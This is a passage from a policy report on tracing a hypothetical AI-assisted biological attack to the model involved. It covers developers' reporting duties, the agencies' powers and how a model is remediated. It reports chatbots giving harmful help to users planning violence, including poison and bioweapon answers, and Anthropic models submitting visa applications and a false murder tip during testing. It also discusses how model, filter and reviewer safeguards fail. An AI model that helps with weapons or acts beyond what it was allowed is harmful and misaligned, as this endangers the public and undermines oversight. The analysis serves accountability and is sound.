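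In the hypothetical two-city attack, the attacker used two accounts with a hosted chatbot and then an open-weight model on a laptop. If police caught him with his phone, they might find one account in an afternoon, and its payment details or network addresses might lead them to the other. But the first account could contain enough evidence to convict him, which would give detectives less reason to spend months on the damaged laptop. They might then never learn that he had also used a second model.

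### What tracing to the model would require

Under FEMA's annex, the response to an intentional attack is complete when, among other things, investigators have attributed the attack to its perpetrators and the authorities have held them accountable. Tracing the attack to an AI model takes evidence that this goal does not require, and some of that evidence is easier to get for one kind of model than for the other.

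| What investigators need | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| The model version | The provider's records | The files on the device |
| The full exchange | The provider's logs or the device | The device only |
| The safeguards in force | The provider's internal records | The attacker's copy and any software he ran with it |
| A repeat of the test | The provider's help, if it still has the old version | Anyone with the same files can do it |

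The version matters because companies replace the model behind a product without changing the product's name. OpenAI released a new main model for ChatGPT in May 2024, two months after the earliest of the Florida State messages, so the messages probably went to more than one model. The chatbot matters too. Security Management describes tests in which researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate and CNN posed as people planning violence. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%, while Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half the time. The tests covered shootings, stabbings and bombings, so the percentages can't be applied to biology, but they show why it would be too vague to find only that an attacker used a chatbot.

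Investigators also need both the attacker's prompts and the chatbot's replies, because the prompts alone do not show what he received. The chatbot may have refused several times before it answered, or it may have drawn on a web page or on a file he had uploaded.

A safeguard can fail at several points, and each failure needs a different correction. The model may answer when it should refuse, an automatic filter may miss the exchange, or a human reviewer may see a warning and do nothing. OpenAI has a system that sends some conversations to human reviewers. Bond reported that when the criminal investigation began in April 2026, the public did not know whether this system had flagged the Florida State suspect's account before the shooting. The chat log alone might not show this, so investigators would also need the provider's internal records.

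Repeating the attacker's questions would help show whether the fault was a fluke, but one repetition would prove little because a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time. If a model gave a dangerous answer in 5% of attempts, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would miss the fault about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Investigators would need 59 attempts to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. They would also have to test the same version of the model, with the same safeguards, that the attacker used, and the provider may have changed either since the attack.

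Whether the AI's help mattered would be the hardest thing to establish. In the Florida State case, OpenAI says ChatGPT gave factual answers that anyone could have found online. That is an argument about uplift, and the suspect may still have used the answers. He may also have already known some of what he asked, such as when his own student union was busiest. In the Las Vegas case, by contrast, Tom's Hardware reports that some of the answers were crucial to planning the explosion.

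To judge fairly whether a chatbot substantially helped an attacker, investigators could first check whether he bought materials, changed his plan or solved a problem soon after it answered him. They could then check whether his training, books or internet searches had given him the same information. If he had read it elsewhere a month earlier, the chatbot probably added little. The case that it helped substantially would be much stronger if he had been stuck for weeks and succeeded the day after an answer, though timing alone could be misleading.

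After a biological attack, laboratory findings could help show whether a chatbot's advice had played a part if investigators also had the chat log. Scientists could compare the agent, and any equipment police had seized, with the steps the chatbot had recommended. A match on an unusual detail found in no ordinary reference work would be strong evidence that the advice had played a part. If only textbook steps matched, the log would show what the attacker had read, but not that he had needed a chatbot to learn it.

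## Must a developer tell the government?

Investigators could skip much of the search for a suspect's accounts if the developer came to them first. The developer could warn the police before an attack if it notices a user who seems to be planning one, or report afterwards if it learns that its model helped. No general federal law requires it to do either. California requires a report after an attack if the attack is large enough, New York will do so from 1 January 2027, and the European Union has a broader version of the same duty.

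### Warning about a dangerous user

In July 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that hundreds of people around the world had asked ChatGPT in the summer of 2025 how to make poisons and biological weapons, and that ChatGPT had given some of them detailed answers. *Report Says 'Hundreds' of Users Asked ChatGPT About Bioweapons and Poisons* (Pearl, 2026) summarises the investigation, which relied partly on current and former employees of the major AI companies. Experts in biology and terrorism later reviewed the exchanges and judged some answers "deadly accurate". OpenAI banned the users but did not notify the authorities. It told the Journal that most of the requests concerned poisons.

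According to the Romanian outlet Mediafax, people familiar with the exchanges could not tell whether the users wanted a weapon or were testing what the chatbot would say. But one user who received instructions for making a poison also mentioned killing their parents, which is harder to explain as curiosity. The Journal found that people had sent similar requests to Claude, Gemini and Grok.

OpenAI says it alerts the police when it identifies "an imminent and credible risk of harm", according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*. OpenAI set that threshold itself. Neither Congress nor the president has required AI companies to report users who ask how to hurt or kill people, so OpenAI broke no federal reporting rule by staying silent. Other companies also use their own discretion. Anthropic described five cases of worrying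 biological research in September 2026 and mentioned telling government authorities about one of them.

Congress requires online companies that come across apparent child sexual abuse material to report it to a national clearing house, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but no comparable duty exists for weapons.

### What the law allows a company to disclose

The Stored Communications Act, which governs how police get customers' records, also limits what a company may volunteer. In general, a company that serves the public may not give the government a customer's messages without a warrant or other legal process. It may do so if it believes "in good faith" that an emergency involving danger of death or serious physical injury requires disclosure without delay. A parallel exception covers account details such as names and network addresses. Both exceptions use the word "may",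 so a company that keeps quiet does not violate the Act. If courts decided that the Act does not cover chatbots, it would not stop their developers from volunteering messages.

OpenAI's threshold is narrower than this exception. Congress removed the word "immediate" from the exception for messages in 2002, so the danger no longer has to be imminent, although disclosure must still be urgent.

The difference matters more for biological weapons than for guns. A person who already owns a rifle can go from talk to attack in a day, so a provider that reports only imminent attacks may still catch him. Someone learning to produce a biological agent may need months, and for most of that time no attack is imminent. By the time one is, he may have stopped asking the AI questions. In the hypothetical two-city attack, a provider using this threshold could have seen months of conversations without reporting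 them.

### Tumbler Ridge

OpenAI had already faced this decision with a user who went on to kill. In June 2025 its monitoring systems flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who had described violent scenarios to ChatGPT. Employees debated whether to tell the police. Some urged the company's leaders to do so, Christian reports in *OpenAI Flagged a Mass Shooter's Troubling Conversations With ChatGPT Before the Incident*. The company decided that the conversations did not pose an "imminent and credible risk" and closed the account, according to ARY News' *OpenAI banned Canada shooting suspect months before attack* (2026).

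On 10 February 2026, a shooter attacked a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, in a summary reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, reports eight dead and at least 25 injured, and names the banned user as the alleged killer. Nobody can know whether a report in June would have prevented the attack. The police would have had eight months to act, but they would have needed grounds to do so.

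OpenAI changed its procedure within weeks. It told the Canadian government that it had made its criteria for reporting users to the police more flexible, because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method and a date. It said it would have reported the account under the new criteria. It also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return.

It is hard to tell how much changed in practice. In July, OpenAI still described its threshold as imminent and credible risk. The company typically refers 15 to 30 cases a year to the police, according to a Wall Street Journal report from May, summarised in Inshorts' *OpenAI staff flagged violent users, it failed to report them*. The report also describes staff pressing for more referrals and the legal team arguing for users' privacy. Most of the chats about poisons and biological weapons predate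 the new criteria, so OpenAI's silence about them is weak evidence of how it would treat such users now.

### Objections to a duty to warn

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, their family quarrels and their worst thoughts, and many would stop if they expected the conversation to reach the police. Talking might have calmed some of them down. Researchers have reason to worry too, since epidemiologists routinely ask how pathogens spread. International Business Times UK reports that AI companies say they need flexibility to deal with threats without disrupting legitimate research.

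Even an accurate filter can flag far more innocent people than plotters, because plotters are so rare. Suppose, with invented figures, that a chatbot has 100 million users and ten of them are planning a serious attack. A filter that caught nine of the ten and wrongly flagged one in every 10,000 other users would produce about 10,000 false alarms, or more than a thousand for each plotter caught. The police could not visit everyone flagged, and a visit can do serious harm to an innocent person.

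Supporters of a reporting duty can reply that companies need not forward every flag. OpenAI already uses human reviewers, the Journal's investigation found a manageable number of users (hundreds worldwide), and the FBI is used to handling biological hoaxes. But a duty could lead companies to report doubtful cases if they risk a fine for staying silent and nothing for reporting too much. The clearing house for child abuse material says it received more than 36 million reports in 2023.

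The privacy objection to a reporting duty is weak as long as the duty covers only what a company has already found. Companies already monitor conversations and ban people for what they write. The duty would change who hears about the worst cases, and it would take that decision away from a company that may prefer to avoid publicity. If the government ordered companies to search conversations, courts might treat the companies as agents of the police and apply the constitutional limits on searches. Congress avoided this problem with child abuse material by requiring companies to report what they find without requiring them to search, but this lets a company escape the duty by not looking.

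Some users would also move to open-weight models, where no company can see what they type. This is a real drawback, although a beginner may find such a model harder to set up, and many people are careless. For example, the Florida State messages were still available to prosecutors a year after the shooting.

A narrow duty to report would avoid most of these objections. It could apply only when a human reviewer has seen a user both ask for help with a biological or chemical weapon and express a wish to hurt someone. That would have covered the user who mentioned their parents. It would miss an attacker who never said why he was asking, and who may be more dangerous. Bills before Congress would require companies to report some users of this kind.

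EU law may already require AI developers to warn the authorities. The Digital Services Act requires hosting services to inform the authorities promptly if they learn of anything that makes them suspect a crime threatening someone's life or safety, including one that is only likely to happen. However, it is unclear whether a chatbot counts as a hosting service.

### Reporting that a model contributed

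The state laws are clearer about what developers must do after an attack. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of its definitions. Both require developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident". The EU's AI Act similarly requires reports of "serious incidents", and a voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines for companies that sign it.

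| | California | New York (from 1 January 2027) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must report | Developers that trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations | The same | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations |
| Harm from a weapon | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same | One death, or serious harm to one person's health |
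| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, as appropriate, national authorities |
| Deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 10 days for a death under the code |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

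The two states can impose these penalties only on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers of frontier models have the same duty to report, but neither act sets a fine for them if they don't.

The number of victims is only one of the tests in the state laws. For a biological or chemical attack, all of the following must also be true:

- the model gave "expert-level assistance" in creating or releasing the weapon;
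- the model materially contributed to the deaths, injuries or damage;
- the risk was foreseeable;
- the risk did not come from information that was publicly available, in substantially similar form, from some source other than an AI model.

The last test makes uplift part of the law, because it depends on what the attacker could have found elsewhere. The developer is the first to apply it. OpenAI argued in the Florida State case that ChatGPT gave facts anyone could have found online, and a developer could use the same kind of argument to decide that it has nothing to report. The words "substantially similar form" allow a counterargument. If a chatbot gathered public facts from 30 scientific papers and arranged them into a plan for one person's equipment, the plan itself was not public. No court has yet had to choose between these readings after an attack.

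The laws also apply only to models designed for "generality of output", which probably excludes specialised biological design tools. The duty to report falls on whoever trained the model, so a company that hosts somebody else's open-weight model has no such duty, even though it holds the logs. SB 53 encourages but does not require developers to report incidents involving less powerful general models.

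Both laws have a faster rule that resembles a duty to warn. If a developer discovers that a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. But a user seeking help with a weapon counts as a critical safety incident only if harm has already occurred, so the hundreds of people who asked ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons would not have triggered the rule. It could apply after a first release if the attacker was still free and had more of the agent. The law firm Wiley points out in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that in New York, telling the police within 24 hours does not excuse the developer from the 72-hour report.

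SB 53 could make some voluntary promises enforceable. A large developer must publish a safety framework that covers how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents, and the state can fine it for breaking that framework. If a developer promised in its framework to notify the FBI of an incident, it could be fined up to $1 million for failing to do so.

### Whether federal action has displaced the state laws

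Federal action has not displaced either law so far. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. A White House legislative framework followed in March 2026, and a proposed Federal Trade Commission policy statement in July. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out that none of these is a statute, and an executive order cannot repeal a state law. The Justice Department joined a legal fight over Colorado's AI law, but the state rewrote the law before any court ruled.

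Congress could override state reporting laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A newer House bill would stop states from imposing new incident-reporting duties on developers, though one of its sponsors now wants to let stricter state laws survive. Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law as of early December 2026, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Doug Fiefia, a Utah legislator who opposes broad pre-emption, told the same panel that catastrophic risks crossing state lines should be a federal matter. Those risks would include an epidemic.

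Illinois has also passed a frontier-model law that includes incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers follow an equivalent federal reporting rule instead if the state approves it, so a federal duty to report could remove most of the duplication without a dispute over pre-emption.

### The hypothetical attack, with 90 deaths and with 12

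Assume that the provider of the chatbot in the two-city attack trained the model itself, that the model is large enough for the state laws to apply, and that New York's law is in force.

Ninety deaths exceed the threshold of 50. If 45 people died in each city, a lawyer would have only a weak argument that these were two incidents, each too small to count, because one person planned both releases with the same help. The seriously ill survivors would probably take each city past 50 anyway. The provider would have to report unless it could show that the help was below expert level, made no material difference or was publicly available in much the same form.

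A developer's deadline to report depends on when it learns of the incident. California's 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and New York's 72 hours begin when it has enough facts for a reasonable belief that one occurred. Neither law requires a developer to search its logs after an attack or to keep conversations in case they are needed later. Suppose the FBI identifies the attacker on day 45 and serves the developer a warrant that day, with enough detail to make the connection clear. New York's report would be due on day 48 and California's on day 60, but the FBI would already know about the chatbot. If the attacker had deleted his chats, the developer might no longer have them or be able to judge how much the model had helped. A court can also forbid the developer to reveal that it has received a warrant, and the state laws contain no instructions for writing a report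 under such an order.

The attacker also used an open-weight model. If that model is large enough, its developer has the same duty, but would learn of the incident only if investigators found the laptop and contacted the developer.

The threshold counts deaths and serious injuries together, so an attack that killed 12 people would meet it with 39 serious injuries but not with 38. Neither law defines "serious injury", and lawyers could dispute whether it includes a patient who recovered after a week in hospital. The anthrax letters of 2001 infected only 22 people, so they would have fallen short however the victims were counted. A small attack might still exceed the $1 billion limit for property damage if it contaminated buildings.

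Both laws define the reportable incident as "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The more natural reading is that the risk has not materialised until the threshold is passed, so a developer that did not report an attack that killed 12 people would have a reasonable defence. A prosecutor could argue for a broader reading, under which 12 deaths qualify if the attack might easily have killed hundreds.

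The EU's AI Act requires a developer to report even a single death that its model led to, directly or indirectly. The developer would have to report in both versions of the case if it offered the model in Europe. The Act's definition of a reportable incident does not specify where the death must happen, so a developer could dispute whether an attack confined to the United States counts.

### Where the reports go

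No recipient has to pass the report to the FBI or HHS. In California, the Office of Emergency Services must review it, and that office or the attorney general "may" send it to the federal government. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, public safety, cybersecurity and national security. New York's office has similar discretion, and the only recipient it must consider is the state attorney general. The EU's AI Act does not require the AI Office to tell American authorities. The 24-hour disclosure could go straight to the FBI, but the developer decides which authority is appropriate.

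Employees could also warn the government. SB 53 protects staff responsible for managing these risks if they tell the state attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This would probably not have protected the OpenAI employees who wanted to report the Tumbler Ridge user, because one person planning a shooting is not a catastrophic risk under the law.

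The state reports would also contain little that helps trace the attack to the model. California and New York ask for the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. They do not ask for the conversations, the model version or the reason the safeguards failed. New York's office may write rules requiring more information after an incident. The European duty also covers possible corrective measures, and the European code of practice calls for an analysis of the cause. Neither state law requires the recipient of a report to investigate the model or lets it order a correction. The main product of the state reports is an annual summary with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

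The most useful part of a developer's records for HHS would be any sign of which agent the attacker had been working on, because doctors treating unexplained cases could then test for it days earlier. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act allows disclosure to any government agency, including a health department, so a provider that connected a user's conversations to the cases could lawfully send those conversations to HHS the same day.

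## Does any agency have to trace the attack to the model and have it fixed?

No federal agency has a duty to trace an attack to the model and have the model fixed. The FBI would probably trace the attack part of the way while building its case, but no agency has to find out why the safeguards failed or see that the developer corrects them. No American agency has a clear power to order a correction either. The developer would decide what to fix, under whatever pressure the White House, the developer's customers and the press applied.

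An agency has a mandate if it must act, an authority if the law lets it act or compel others to act, and a capability if it has the people, equipment and access to do the work. Having one doesn't guarantee having another. A university laboratory might be able to find the fault in a chatbot but has no legal authority to demand the chat logs.

| Agency | Mandate | Authority | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
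| FBI | To solve the crime, not to explain the model's failure | Can get records through the courts, but cannot order a correction | Good at digital forensics, but would need help testing a model |
| HHS and CDC | To lead the health response | None over AI models | Expert in the disease rather than the software |
| Homeland Security and its cyber agency, CISA | To coordinate the response and protect computer systems | Mostly advisory towards private companies | Skilled at handling computer break-ins |
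| Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | To test models for security risks by agreement | None without the developer's consent | Probably the best fit |
| Energy Department laboratories | None for chatbots | None over biological information | Strong, with secure facilities |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | To police unfair and deceptive business practices | Might win an order after a long case | Would need outside experts |
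| Super Intelligence Force | To plan and advise | No evident power to compel | Relies on other agencies |

### The FBI and the health agencies

The FBI has the strongest mandate to investigate, but only to solve the crime. Section 2332b of the U.S. Code gives the attorney general "primary investigative responsibility" for federal crimes of terrorism, and a Justice Department regulation makes the FBI the lead investigator. Agents would learn from the attacker's chats which chatbot he had used, but they could build their case without finding out why the chatbot's filter didn't catch him.

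A search warrant lets the FBI collect evidence but not redesign a product. In 2016 the FBI persuaded a judge to order Apple to write software that would help unlock a dead gunman's iPhone. The judge relied on the All Writs Act, an eighteenth-century law that lets courts issue orders in support of their own proceedings. Apple fought the order, and the government dropped it after getting into the phone another way. An order to strengthen a chatbot's safeguards for everybody else would be harder to justify under the Act, since it would not help the FBI carry out a search.

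The Justice Department has since set up a task force, which includes the FBI, to coordinate AI cases. ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse* describes the memorandum of 13 October 2026 that created it to deal with foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters that misuse advanced AI. If the task force asks, prosecutors should tell it when they open an AI-related investigation and again before they bring charges. This could help officials notice when two attackers have exploited the same weakness. One of the task force's leaders also wants to press companies to maintain safeguards over how their systems behave, but an internal memorandum cannot give the department new powers over companies.

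The Public Health Service Act gives the health secretary an equally clear mandate for a different job, which is to lead the federal medical response to a public-health emergency. The act also lets the secretary investigate the "cause, treatment, or prevention" of a disease, but it would be a stretch to read "cause" as including a chatbot that helped someone spread anthrax. The CDC can take measures to stop a disease from spreading, but the Supreme Court read that power narrowly in 2021, when it ended the CDC's pandemic ban on evictions. The Court compared the power to measures such as fumigating buildings and destroying infected articles, so judges are unlikely to extend it to software.

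### The technical agencies

The Department of Homeland Security coordinates the federal response to major incidents, and its Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) helps companies deal with hacking. CISA can issue binding orders to civilian federal agencies, but it mostly advises private companies. SecurityWeek reported that in 2024 CISA brought more than 50 AI experts from government and industry to a Microsoft office in Virginia to practise for AI emergencies. The exercise covered incidents that jeopardise the "confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of an AI system or of connected systems and information.

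That definition comes from computer security and does not fit a dangerous answer well. If a chatbot explains a weapon to an attacker, nobody has stolen data, and the service may be working normally for everyone else. A lawyer could argue that a user who gets around a model's safeguards has damaged its integrity, but that argument would not cover a case where the model answered without any such workaround.

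More recent guidance is also voluntary, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). In October 2026, CISA, the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published practices for handling incidents, including those during training.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, has the most suitable skills. The Commerce Department founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. When the department announced the new name in June 2025, it gave CAISI the job of making voluntary agreements with developers and leading unclassified tests of AI capabilities that might threaten national security, including in biosecurity and chemical weapons. This is close to tracing an attack to a model and having it fixed, but CAISI's role is to evaluate models, and it has no duty to investigate after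 an attack. Because the agreements are voluntary, a developer can also refuse to cooperate.

A developer that cooperates can correct a fault quickly. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two security weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a computer, and that the company fixed them within one business day. Those weaknesses could have let an intruder take over a user's session, so the quick fix is little evidence of how long it would take to correct a model that gives dangerous biological advice. CAISI also found them before a disaster, when OpenAI had no lawsuit to fear and good reason to accept free help.

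The government may have assigned more of this work without telling the public. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the most advanced models but decided not to publish it, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). So outsiders cannot check whether the framework gives any agency a role after an attack.

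The Energy Department's laboratories could do some of the most sensitive testing, because their weapons scientists already work with secret information. But the department's special legal powers cover nuclear weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the government can ask a court to stop someone from disclosing nuclear-weapon data, even if that person worked it out independently. Congress has created no equivalent for biology. In 1979 the government used the Act to stop *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. It would have the same difficulty containing a model that people had already copied.

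### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The name follows an executive order from the week before that told agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI, in most official documents, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates 'Super Intelligence Force' for AI Policy* (2026). Trump's founding post, reproduced in RedState's *Trump Unveils New Super Intelligence Force After White House Accord* (2026), tasks the force with coordinating federal efforts to keep the United States ahead in AI and does not mention weapons or faulty models.

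The charter is more relevant because it makes Clayton responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats", a phrase quoted in Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn't leave workers behind*. It also covers biosecurity, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. An AI-enabled biological attack would surely count as such a threat, so the force has a mandate to plan for one. Its plan could assign an agency to trace the attack to the model, but the duty to plan doesn't itself require anyone to do that work.

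Five days after the announcement, the force went much further. It told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and "remedy any and all harm", and that this was "not optional", as Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) report in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*. It also told them to put safeguards in place so that failures would not happen again. The force was responding to two reports about Anthropic's models. Anthropic had told the government that one of its models had submitted 20 visa applications through the State Department's public website during testing, and police in Philadelphia said another submission from an Anthropic model had given them a false tip about a murder.

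Taken literally, that is an order to fix the problem. But the statement cited no law and, as Curi and colleagues point out, did not explain how the government would enforce it or what the penalties would be. Anthropic had also reported the incidents itself and said they had stopped, so the episode does not show what would happen if a company refused. The charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should have a legal duty to notify the government of breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, which suggests they do not have one now.

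The task force adopted the charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October. It commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government about hacks, "jailbreaks" (ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks*.

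The charter gives the force 120 days. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, counts them from the October meeting, which would put the deadline at about 12 February 2027. In December 2026 the force is therefore still deciding what the government's role should be. STL.News reports that it is to consider how the government could respond better under existing authorities. Those authorities give agencies little power to have a model corrected. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, complained that the force lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, Hindustan Times reports. Congressional backing matters because a president can coordinate agencies alone but generally needs a statute to give them new powers over private companies.

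The White House also has fewer biosecurity specialists than it once did. Its team had grown to as many as 30 people by the end of the Biden administration, before cuts early in Trump's second term, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026). By August 2026 the administration was trying to rebuild its defences against bioweapons. A larger team could improve coordination during an attack, but it would have no more power over developers than the force does.

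### The White House accord

The force is also overseeing an accord that Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company on 29 September 2026. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The companies agreed to let independent auditors assess whether their systems work as intended. They also agreed to try to stop their tools from hacking or otherwise gaining access to systems "in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

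At a meeting on 3 December, the companies set deadlines. Each is to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. By that date they will also "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

According to the White House's account of the meeting, quoted in Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), the companies will announce a timetable for technical controls on their models in areas "including cybersecurity and biosecurity". But the stated aim is to stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. The concern is a model that does something nobody asked for, whereas a chatbot that helps an attacker may do exactly what he asks without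 accessing any outside system.

An auditor who already knew the company's filters and staff could start looking for the fault on the first day, while a federal agency would first have to negotiate access. But the company hires the auditor, and the published commitments do not require an audit after an attack or require anyone to publish the findings.

### Could existing powers force a correction?

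If a developer refused to act, the government would have to adapt laws written for other purposes. It could act against a Chinese company more easily than an American one, because several of the strongest powers depend on a foreign connection.

Under export controls, for example, the Commerce Department can require a licence before a company sends sensitive technology abroad or releases it to some foreign nationals inside the United States. The rules also restrict exports that the sender knows will support biological or chemical weapons, and the department can notify a particular company that it needs a licence. If the department could require a licence for a hosted model, and the provider could not tell which users were foreign, the provider might have to close the model to everyone, which would stop the danger without correcting the model. The legal argument would be difficult if the attacker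 and all his known contacts were American. Export controls also generally do not cover technology that its owner has already published, which would include openly released weights.

The Defense Production Act might be more useful for tracing. It lets the president give government contracts priority over a company's other work and collect information about industries important to national defence. President Biden used the information power in a 2023 order that made developers of the largest models report their safety tests, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. A president could try to use the same power to demand records about a failed safeguard. It is less clear that a president could use the Act to make a company withdraw a product, since the contract power exists to get things made. The biosecurity report by Sherwood-Randall and colleagues has an appendix on the Act.

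The president's emergency economic powers come from a 1977 law, which requires an unusual and extraordinary threat originating wholly or largely outside the United States. A lone American using an American chatbot would not meet that test. A foreign model might, and the Commerce Department has used rules based partly on this law to ban foreign software. In 2024 it barred the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus programs to Americans or updating them, but people who already had the programs could keep running them. The law also exempts "informational materials," which would give an AI company another argument in court.

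Under sections 177 and 229D of the U.S. Code, the government can sue for an injunction against conduct that the biological and chemical weapons laws prohibit. Those laws require knowledge, so a developer that did not know its model was helping an attacker would not have broken them. Its position would be weaker if the FBI explained the fault and it left the model unchanged. Even then, the government's case for an injunction would be stronger after a chemical attack than after a biological one, because the biological weapons law has a narrower ban on assistance.

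Consumer protection law is the most flexible option. The FTC can act against practices that cause consumers substantial injury they cannot reasonably avoid, unless the benefits outweigh the injury. It has brought cases over harm to people who never used the product, as might be true of those killed in an attack. In 2021 it acted against SpyFone, which sold phone-monitoring software without taking reasonable steps to ensure that buyers used it lawfully. The people harmed were those being monitored, and the FTC banned the company from the surveillance business. The FTC has also made companies delete AI models trained on improperly obtained data.

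A chatbot is different because nearly all of its users want something harmless, and the FTC would have to weigh those benefits. The agency has also become less willing to hold an AI company responsible for possible misuse by its customers. In December 2025 it cancelled its order against Rytr, a writing tool that could generate fake reviews. An attack that killed 90 people would be a far graver injury than fake reviews, but an FTC case can take months or years. The FTC could bring a simpler case for deception if a company had falsely advertised that its model could not help with weapons.

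The government can also punish a company without invoking any safety rule. It designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought to restrict certain military uses of its technology, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*. Anthropic challenged the government's actions in court. A company under this kind of pressure can lose government business, but nobody is required to fix a model, and in this dispute the developer wanted the tighter limits.

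Pressure alone may be enough to get the model fixed. Few companies would want it known that they had left a chatbot unchanged after it helped to kill 90 people. Anthropic is planning to sell shares to the public, and its filing lists enforcement actions and licensing restrictions as business risks. The lack of a legal power to require a fix matters more if the developer is small, foreign or convinced that its model was not at fault. It also matters if a developer makes a superficial fix and declares the problem solved, because no agency has to check.

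### What correcting a model would involve

The first step is to save the evidence, including the version of the model that the attacker used. The provider would probably want to change the model right away, and it should, but only after saving a copy. Lawyers could argue over whether a police preservation request covers an old version of the model. Deliberately destroying evidence to obstruct the investigation would be a crime, but no federal rule requires developers to keep every retired version.

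Next, somebody has to reproduce the failure. This is dangerous because a successful test produces the same advice that the attacker received. The testers would need a secure room, a biologist or chemist who could judge whether the advice was correct, somebody who understood the model, and limits on who saw the results. The Department of Energy's laboratories could provide the setting and CAISI the experience with models, but neither could start without the developer's cooperation or another agency's legal help.

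The fix depends on what failed. If a filter missed the conversation, the provider can adjust it in days. If the model answered too readily, the provider may have to retrain it, which takes longer and can make it refuse legitimate questions from doctors and researchers. If an employee saw a warning and ignored it, changing the software won't help. While it worked on a fix, the provider could restrict biological questions, as Anthropic did when it released Claude Fable 5.

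Testing the correction takes far more attempts than finding the fault. Suppose the model gave a dangerous answer 5% of the time, and after the correction it refuses 59 times in a row. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is now below 5%. To show with the same confidence that it is below one in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 refusals in a row. At a rate of one in 1,000, an attacker who tried 1,000 times would still have a 63% chance of getting a dangerous answer (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63), unless the provider noticed him and closed his account.

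The last step is to check other developers' models, since companies train them in similar ways and a question that gets past one model's safeguards may get past another's. The developer of the model used in the attack would have to describe the fault to its competitors without revealing it to other attackers. A government agency would be well placed to pass on the details, but the developer might not want its competitors to have them, and no agency has a duty to collect and distribute them.

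None of these steps can recall an open-weight model, because downloaded copies keep working. The developer can revoke the licence and ask websites to remove their copies, but an attacker who already has the model can ignore this. If 10,000 people have downloaded the model and 99.9% of them delete it, ten copies remain, and anyone who has one can make more. People may also have built modified versions under other names.

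Remediation would still do some good. Companies that host the model could add filters or withdraw it, which would stop people who cannot run it themselves. Officials who knew exactly what advice the model had given could also watch for the materials needed to follow it, but they would have to assume that the old version remained available.

### Who investigates AI failures now

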